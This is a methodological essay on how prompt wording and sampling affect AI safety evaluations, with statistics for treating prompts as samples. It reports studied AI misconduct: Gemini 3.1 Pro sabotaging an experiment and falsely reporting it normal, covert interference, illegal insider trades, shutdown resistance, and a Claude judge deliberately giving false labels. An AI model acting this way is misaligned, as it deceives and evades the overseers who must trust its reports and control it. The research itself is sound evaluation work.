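An existence claim also needs an accurate record of what the model did. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* examines whether models misbehave more when told they are in real use than when told they are being evaluated. OpenAI's o1 scored +0.40 on this measure, the largest effect in the project, but a scoring error caused it. Some scenarios began with an empty output file, which the scoring program counted as a covert violation before the model had written anything. Of the 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives, and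 o1's corrected score was zero.

The project's scoring also missed real behavior. In one scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 learned that its company was about to deploy a harmful AI system. It acted covertly against the system in 12% of runs and objected openly in the other 88%. Because the scoring program counted only covert action, the model appeared to have mostly ignored the problem.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents most of its results as evidence only that a behavior can occur. In one simulation, a model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself. In this role, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the run finish and reported that it had gone normally.

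Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs, although most sometimes interfered openly. The researchers warn against using these figures to rank the models, because they developed the scenario by testing it on a few of the models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 95% confidence interval for 11 runs out of 20 is about 34% to 74%, and a rewritten scenario could produce a rate well outside that range.

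### Insider trading in 36 wordings

A retest of a simulated insider-trading scenario shows how much a rate can change. In the original, which Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues published in 2023, the model trades stocks for a company in financial trouble. A colleague sends it a tip about an unannounced merger and mentions that management would be unhappy if anyone discovered that they had used the tip. The model can then make the illegal trade or decline.

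Henselmans and Prinzhorn (2025) of the Aithos Foundation describe the retest in *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*. They compared 36 formulations that differed in names, sentence structure, punctuation and minor numbers, and some were complete rewrites of the scenario. They ran each formulation 300 times on seven models at a temperature of 0.7.

Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.1, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Qwen3-235B all made the illegal trade at rates that depended heavily on the formulation. Three of the four never made it under some formulations and made it in 70% to 88% of runs under others. Llama-3.3-70B had a spread of 88.7 points. Changing only the name of the company that the model worked for had a large effect:

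| Company name | Runs in which Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade |
|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc (the original) | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs per name, chance would usually move each figure by less than 6 points, so it can't explain the differences. A researcher who tested only the original name might have reported that the model breaks the law about three-quarters of the time, while one who tested only Meridian Partners would have reported less than half. The claim that the model sometimes breaks the law holds under all four names.

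Rewording whole sentences generally had more effect than changing names or formatting, but some of the rewrites are not quite equivalent to the original. In the original, the colleague says the stock "will skyrocket", while one rewrite says it "should jump significantly", which makes the gain less certain and therefore less tempting. Changing the company name doesn't raise this problem unless the model associates "Phoenix" with a firm recovering from ruin, and four names are too few to test that.

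GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the trade under every wording of the prompt. Henselmans and Prinzhorn note that this alone doesn't show that the models are robust in general. The models may be insensitive to the wording, or they may be so unlikely to make the trade that any effect of the wording is too small to see.

The figures for Llama-3.3-70B show how such a floor could hide an effect. Its odds of making the trade were about 0.75 to 1 at Meridian Partners and 7.5 to 1 at Phoenix Asset Management, so changing the name multiplied the odds by ten. If the change had the same effect on a model that makes the trade once in 10,000 runs, the rate would rise to about once in 1,000. A test with 300 runs would probably record no violations under either name. The low rate is still good news for someone who wants to use the model, but it isn't evidence that the model ignores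 irrelevant details.

### Why the published wording scored higher

All four models that made the trade did so more often under the published wording than on average across the variants. Henselmans and Prinzhorn had expected the opposite, since developers might have trained newer models to behave well in a well-known scenario. They suggest that the original wording may contain subtle cues that encourage insider trading, which the rewrites removed. Alternatively, the models may have seen the scenario in their training data and learned to imitate the misbehavior reported with it, even though the original researchers had included a marker string meant to keep it out of training data.

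A third explanation is selection. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the original result came from a red-teaming exercise, and red-teamers look for prompts that produce failures. A wording chosen because it produced failures unusually often will tend to produce more of them than its rewrites, even if no model was trained on it. This resembles the subtle-cues explanation but doesn't require anyone to have added the cues on purpose.

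The foundation's follow-up, *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, compared the published prompt with 200 variants, split equally among much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer versions. Each model received each prompt 100 times. Claude Sonnet 4 again never made the trade. Qwen 3 made it in about 31% of runs with the published prompt and at similar rates with variants of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 made it in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt and close to zero with much shorter ones. Its rates with longer prompts were high but varied widely.

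The follow-up favors the explanation that exposure in training created a weak spot in Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. But Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the scenario in training, also misbehaved more with the published prompt and others of similar length than with much shorter or longer ones. The foundation suggests that the published prompt's combination of length, structure and framing may be effective at eliciting misbehavior from older models like this one. That could explain the newer models' behavior too. Qwen 3 misbehaved at similar rates on reworded prompts of the same length, which suggests that it was not responding to memorized sentences.

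Prompt length is also a confounder. A much shorter prompt has less room for the pressure that makes the trade tempting, and the original study found that the amount of pressure affected how often the model broke the law. The low rates with short prompts may therefore be due to a milder situation. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots*, a shorter account of the same experiment, leaves the cause open.

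### Clearer instructions about shutdown

Rewording can also help explain a finding. Palisade Research reported that some models sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of math problems, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether the cause was a conflict between two instructions. In their version, the model requests problems one at a time, and after the third request it is told that the next request will shut it down. They counted the model as complying only if it made that request immediately.

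| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (shutdown not mentioned in advance) | 7% |
| Solve the problems, and allow a shutdown if one is announced | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown only after they are finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs that used the clearer instructions. In 89% of the cases where Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction to allow a shutdown, its written reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

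These changes alter what the prompt asks for, unlike a new company name, so the model should respond to them. The existence claim still holds, because Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply immediately in 16% of runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Not all of those runs were sabotage, because trying to save its work first also counted as a failure. The character claim is weaker, because a strong drive for self-preservation should have appeared when the model was told it would be wiped and replaced.

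Critics of the DeepMind team's post argue that it overlooks the main concern. If a model works out that shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, it has a reason to resist, whether or not it values its own survival. An explicit instruction can block that reasoning in one case but not in others. The team answers that a goal set in a prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task, and that the experiment gives little evidence that the model has a goal of the second kind.

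The perfect compliance was also obtained with particular wordings. Palisade's own attempts at clearer instructions had not completely eliminated resistance. When the DeepMind team tested Palisade's instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than the team's. The team acknowledges that resistance could reappear in a modified version of the test.

### Tests that vary the scenario on purpose

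A five-day project in mid-2026 shows how hard it is to measure these effects with limited resources. Participants in an AI safety training program applied 26 prompt variations to tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on 14 models. Most of the results were inconsistent across models and tests, and more capable models were not clearly more consistent. The main exception was that models, especially some of the weaker ones, became more sycophantic when the prompt presented the situation as hypothetical.

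The project used only two or three base prompts per test and ran each variation four times, so a few unusual answers could change a result. With 26 variations and three tests, about four of the 78 combinations would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none had a real effect. Making a question hypothetical also changes its framing, so a different answer may be reasonable. On the sycophancy test, though, almost all the models' answers varied more between different prompts than between repeated runs of the same prompt, so wording did have some effect.

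*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, done at the UK AI Security Institute partly in response to the criticism by Summerfield and colleagues. The team built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something its users would not approve of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing it. They varied 12 features of each scenario independently and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

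Six of the features were strategic: they changed what a model with its own aims would gain by misbehaving. These included a conflict between the model's goals and its users' goals, and a threat to replace the model. The other six included instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant text, the date, and the name of the tag in which the model writes its reasoning.

Järviniemi and colleagues study changes in misbehavior and not its absolute rate. Their statistical model is:

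log-odds of misbehavior = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

Here b is a baseline for each model and scenario, and each c is the effect of one feature F. Suppose a threat doubles the odds of misbehavior. It would raise a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to about 50%. If rewording a scenario changes only b, a study will find a different rate but the same effect for the threat. A claim about what makes misbehavior more likely can therefore hold after rewording even when a claim about its rate does not, unless the new wording also changes c.

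Järviniemi and colleagues also tried to avoid an error they call circular analysis. In their first scenarios, the models typically didn't misbehave at all, so they had to revise the scenarios until some did. Suppose a threat has no effect on how often models misbehave, but wording alone can move the rate anywhere from 0% to 40%, with an average of 10%. A researcher rewrites a scenario that contains a threat until the rate reaches 40%, then deletes the threat. Because the deletion also changes the wording, the rate will probably fall toward 10%, and the threat will seem to have caused the misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

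Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the misbehavior. Among the strategic features, giving the model a goal and creating a conflict between its goals and its users' had the most consistent effects. When either had a clear effect on a given model in a given scenario, it increased misbehavior 92% of the time. Changing the name of the reasoning tag had very little effect on average. Irrelevant text increased misbehavior in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's.

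This is better evidence of a general tendency than a high rate in one scenario would be. The tag's small average effect could still be the average of opposite effects in different scenarios. None of the 12 features was a paraphrase of the whole scenario, so the study doesn't show whether its effects would persist under the kind of rewriting that changed Llama-3.3-70B's behavior.

Even a consistent effect may be hard to interpret. Goal conflict had especially large effects on the Claude 4.5 models, mainly in a scenario where a user asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which counted as misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues think caution might explain this as well as bad motives. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they might be in a test, so they may behave differently in real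 use.

Lynch and colleagues similarly changed one sentence at a time to study whether an LLM judge gives false labels when it dislikes how the labels will be used. The judge read 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with political surveillance. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The table shows how often Claude Mythos Preview, as the judge, wrongly answered "compliant" in 90 calls under each prompt.

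| Prompt | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" transcripts will be used to discourage such behavior | 85.6% |
| No stated use for the labels | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" transcripts will be used to discourage such behavior | 16.7% |
| First prompt, with a stricter definition of compliance | 6.7% |
| First prompt, with an option to decline | 4.4% |

The first three rows show that the stated use of the label affected the judge's answer, since the transcripts and the correct label stayed the same. The last two show how much the rate depended on the rest of the prompt. Under the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no usable label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. Six of the 22 usable labels were wrong.

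Results from other Claude models show more clearly that the effect can survive such changes. When given the option to decline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of calls and Claude Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. When the researchers reversed the stated use of the labels, no Claude judge gave the wrong label in more than 3.3% of calls.

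## How many prompts it takes to establish an effect

Claude judges gave false labels under several versions of the prompt, which makes the result more convincing than one from a single version. How many versions a study needs depends on how much the effect varies between them. The standard way to work out the number is to treat the prompts in a study as a sample from all the prompts the researcher could have used.

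### Prompts as a sample

Brain-imaging studies have a similar problem with the words and pictures they show people. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, compare two titles for an imaginary paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but the usual analysis supports only the first, because it accounts for variation between people but not between words. If "chair" happens to produce an unusually strong response in everyone, testing more people only increases confidence in a difference that comes from one word.

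Westfall and colleagues used simulations to estimate the size of this error. When responses varied moderately from one stimulus (a word or picture) to the next, allowing for that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average in studies with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. With 64 participants and 16 stimuli, the reduction was 67%.

A whole literature can depend on one set of materials. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the idea that groups make riskier decisions than individuals. Nearly all the research on it used a single set of materials, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

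A researcher who puts 1,000 items into one template has sampled many items but only one wording. The result supports a claim about how the model responds to that wording, but a claim about its general behavior also requires a sample of wordings.

### The margin of error with one prompt and with twenty

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model rates job applications higher when the applicant has a man's name. Each of N applications appears with both names under V prompt variants, and the researcher repeats everything R times. If the applications and variants are random samples, the uncertainty in the average difference is:

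variance of the mean = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(N × V) + σ²(repetition)/(N × V × R)

Here σ(item) is the standard deviation of the difference across applications, and σ(prompt) is the standard deviation of the average difference across variants. The item × prompt term covers variants that raise the difference for some applications and lower it for others. The repetition term covers variation from random sampling. The last two terms are usually small because their denominators are large.

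Take an invented case in which the measured difference is 10 points, σ(item) is 40 and σ(prompt) is 8. The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Leaving out the two small terms gives these results:

| Design | Variance of the mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, one prompt, prompt variance ignored | 1,600/1,000 = 1.6 | 7.5 to 12.5 |
| 1,000 items, one prompt | 1.6 + 64 = 65.6 | −5.9 to 25.9 |
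| 100,000 items, one prompt | 0.016 + 64 = 64.016 | −5.7 to 25.7 |
| 1,000 items, 20 prompts | 1.6 + 64/20 = 4.8 | 5.7 to 14.3 |

With one prompt, the interval includes zero, so the researcher can't rule out that, on average, the model has no bias or even favors women. Using a hundred times as many applications barely narrows the interval, because N doesn't appear in the prompt term. Using twenty prompts narrows it enough to exclude zero.

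A researcher who tests only one prompt also cannot estimate σ(prompt), and would have to take the figure of 8 from another study or test more variants.

The intervals in the first two rows come from the same data, but the narrow one is correct for a claim about that one prompt and the wide one for a claim about prompts like it. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for test questions in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions the test might have included.

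Keller and colleagues used results from 22 models on three tests to compare ways of estimating benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. The intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* explains. The report is about sampling questions, not prompts, but the same reasoning applies to prompts.

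Messing found that adding data without adding prompts made confidence intervals less likely to contain the correct value. The study used 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' replies. Three LLM judges scored them under five prompt variants, and the goal was to estimate the average score over all 15 combinations of judge and prompt. If a researcher had used only one combination, the usual 95% interval would have contained that average close to 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The larger sample narrowed the interval around the result for one judge and one prompt, which often differed from the overall average.

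In the insider-trading test, Llama-3.3-70B made the illegal trade in 65.4% of runs on average, across four company names with 300 runs each. Counting only the random variation between runs gives an interval of about 63% to 68%. Treating the four names as a sample of possible names widens the interval to about 32% to 99%.

### Using more prompts without more calls

Testing 20 prompts doesn't have to take 20 times as many model calls as testing one. The researcher in the invented case could divide the 1,000 applications among the 20 variants, 50 to each. The item term is still 1,600/1,000 and the prompt term is still 64/20, but the item × prompt term is now divided by 1,000 instead of 20,000. This makes the interval only a little wider than if every application had gone through every variant. Westfall and colleagues similarly suggest showing different stimuli to different participants. However,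 50 applications give only a rough estimate for each variant, which makes it hard to see which variants behave differently.

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) describes a statistical method that uses patterns across prompts and questions to estimate results for combinations that researchers haven't tested. On MMLU, the method could estimate how accuracy was distributed over 100 templates using only as many evaluations as it takes to test two templates in full.

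Repeating an identical prompt is usually a poor use of model calls, since new items and new prompts also average out the randomness of sampling. In Messing's simulations with MMLU, asking each question three times in the same words produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same number of calls first for more questions and then for more prompts. Asking each question once with one prompt worked well until the questions ran out. After that, only new prompts reduced the error, eventually by about half.

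### An average effect that some prompts reverse

Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the average effect but doesn't reduce how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. In the invented case, the bias toward men averages 10 points, with a standard deviation of 8 across prompts. If the effects follow a normal distribution, about 11% of prompts would show a bias toward women, even if the researcher knew the average exactly.

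The number of prompts a study needs therefore depends mainly on the ratio of the average effect to the prompt standard deviation. The table assumes a normal distribution and enough items that only variation between prompts matters. It also accounts for estimating the standard deviation from the same prompts, which widens the interval when there are few prompts.

| Average effect ÷ prompt standard deviation | Fewest prompts for a 95% interval that excludes zero | Prompts that reverse the effect |
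|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 18 | 31% |
| 1 | 7 | 16% |
| 1.25 (the invented case) | 5 | 11% |
| 2 | 4 | 2% |
| 3 | 3 | 0.1% |

These minimums assume that the sample's average and standard deviation match the true values. A study that uses the minimum could still miss the effect by chance, as often as half the time in the first row, so a careful researcher would use more prompts.

Some effects are near the top of this table. In *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), 13 small open models answered questionnaires under different personas and different but equivalent prompts. In most configurations, switching to an equivalent prompt shifted the answers more than the baseline persona did.

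The estimated share of reversals can be wrong if the effects aren't normally distributed across prompts. Suppose half of the prompts produce an effect of 18 points and the other half produce 2. The average is still 10 and the standard deviation is still 8, but no prompt reverses the effect. The useful finding would then be what distinguishes the two groups, as the conditional view would suggest.

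### Why estimates of prompt variance disagree

Published estimates of how much prompts matter seem to contradict each other. Messing reports that prompts account for very small shares of the variance, while *Brittlebench* reports large shares.

Messing's framework, total evaluation error, extends the formula with terms for the LLM judge, the temperature and the model being tested. In one application, three LLM judges rated 141 replies from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast on AILuminate, a test of whether models' replies are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating, and disagreement between judges about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%.

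That last figure is weak evidence of how sensitive the four tested models are, because their replies were fixed and only the judges' instructions varied. The wording of those instructions also accounted for more than 0.5% of the variance, since a further 12.4% came from wordings that affected some judges differently from others.

The large share for judges means that a safety score from one judge has the same weakness as an effect measured with one prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that when judges differ in which models they favor, adding judges can reduce the resulting uncertainty in comparisons between models, but adding items can't. A judge that is equally harsh to every model doesn't affect the comparison, and neither does a prompt that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

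Messing's analysis of MMLU uses no judge and varies the prompts given to the tested models. All the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

In *Brittlebench*, by contrast, prompt changes accounted for roughly half the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Several differences between the studies help explain the gap.

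*Brittlebench* used harsher prompt changes than Messing, whose variants reworded the instructions and left the questions alone. The typos, missing words and padding in *Brittlebench* lowered most models' accuracy far more than paraphrasing did. The choice of variants also matters in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, where prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality. Its ten prompts included a creative persona and advice to avoid generic ideas. A study with only typos and paraphrases would probably have found a smaller share.

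The two studies also analyze different kinds of variance. Messing analyzes the variance of an average score, and *Brittlebench* analyzes the variance of individual right-or-wrong answers. Suppose a model answers only questions 1 to 50 correctly under one prompt and only questions 51 to 100 correctly under another. Its accuracy is 50% under both, so the choice of prompt doesn't affect the average. But every answer depends on the prompt, so by the *Brittlebench* measure the prompt accounts for all of the variance.

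In the invented hiring case, by contrast, the prompt accounts for only 4% of the variance of single results (64 out of 1,664) but 98% of the variance of the average over 1,000 applications with one prompt (64 out of 65.6). The share rises because averaging removes nearly all of the variation between applications.

Messing's shares also depend on the number of prompts and questions in the design. The prompt share for MMLU was 2.7% after averaging over four variants. With a single variant, the prompt terms would be four times as large and make up about 10% of the total. Testing more than the 200 questions in that analysis would raise the prompt share further by shrinking the item term.

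Finally, a high share can mean that a test has become too easy. Suppose a model gets 96 of 100 questions right under every prompt and the other four right under half of the prompts. Prompt changes then account for 51% of the variance in its answers, even though its accuracy can vary by at most four points. *Brittlebench* offers this kind of explanation for MMLU and GPQA, where prompt changes accounted for over half of the variance. The explanation is less convincing for GPQA, whose questions are very hard for small open models. Those models may be mostly guessing, which would also make their answers change often.

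The variance of the average is more relevant when a study averages a bias over hundreds of items, while the variance of single answers is more relevant when a study draws its conclusion from one or two moral dilemmas.

### Choosing a prompt after seeing the results

The formula assumes that researchers choose their prompts without knowing the results. Suppose the model in the hiring case has no bias on average, and a researcher tries ten prompts and reports only the one with the largest bias toward men. The reported bias would average about 12 points, since the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the researcher used 1,000 applications and ignored the prompt variance, the interval would be about 10 to 15 points and would seem to establish a bias.

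Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how far such choices can change the conclusions of studies that use models to label text. For example, a model might label sentences from British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing so that a researcher can test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 such hypotheses with labels from 18 models, including GPT-4o and open models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used five to seven prompts for each labeling task and compared the conclusions with those from human labels.

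In 68.3% of cases where the human labels showed a significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a significant difference in the opposite direction. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination gave a significant difference.

These figures show what a dishonest or careless researcher could do with at least 90 combinations to choose from. Even a method with a false positive rate of 5% would produce at least one false positive 99% of the time over 90 independent attempts. Some of the models were also so weak that few researchers would choose them. Llama-3.2-1B had an overall error rate of 50.3%, compared with 52.6% for labels assigned at random. But when Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, a false positive was still possible in 69.7% of cases.

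A researcher who picked one combination without looking at the results would reverse a real difference much less often, in 4% to 16% of cases depending on the model. But even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, most often by missing a real difference.

*Large Language Model Hacking* also reports that prompt engineering accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in these errors. That figure covers only whether the prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, so it doesn't show that wording was unimportant. The analysis as a whole explained just 15% of the variation, and Baumann and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that performance varied greatly between paraphrases.

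One recommendation is that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results for every combination they try. Registration prevents them from choosing a prompt for its result, and full reporting lets readers calculate the prompt variance themselves.

### Which prompts belong in the sample

Researchers have to judge, rather than calculate, which prompts count as variants of the same question. Messing's MMLU analysis originally had a fifth variant that left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it were cut short. Including this variant and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

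Messing excluded the prompt without the formatting instruction under a general rule that variants must have the same task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Excluding it makes sense for a study of what a model knows, but a company that wants to know how often its software will fail when a programmer forgets the formatting instruction should include such prompts.

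Under Messing's rule, the typos in *Brittlebench* would not qualify either, because they alter the content of the question. They meet the looser standard in *Brittlebench*, which requires only that the correct answer stay the same. Both rules are defensible, but they define different populations of prompts, so a study's estimate of prompt variance can be large or small depending on which rule it uses. Choosing a rule is harder for questions about opinions and values, which have no correct answer to hold constant. For instance, if half of a study's variants tell the model to speak as a world citizen, the average may combine answers to two different questions.

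The formula also requires a random sample of prompts, but there is no list of all possible prompts to draw from. Researchers usually write the variants themselves or have a model paraphrase an original. Twenty paraphrases of one prompt are probably more alike than 20 prompts written independently by different people. If so, the estimated prompt variance will be too small and the interval too narrow. Asking several people to each write a prompt from the same description of the question would give a more realistic sample.

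Even a good sample of prompts can't correct an error that all the prompts share. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons under several prompting methods. They compared the ratings with estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned. The choice of model, prompting method or both reliably accounted for only 15% of the error. The models tended to make the same mistakes, and combining their ratings worsened the match with student learning.
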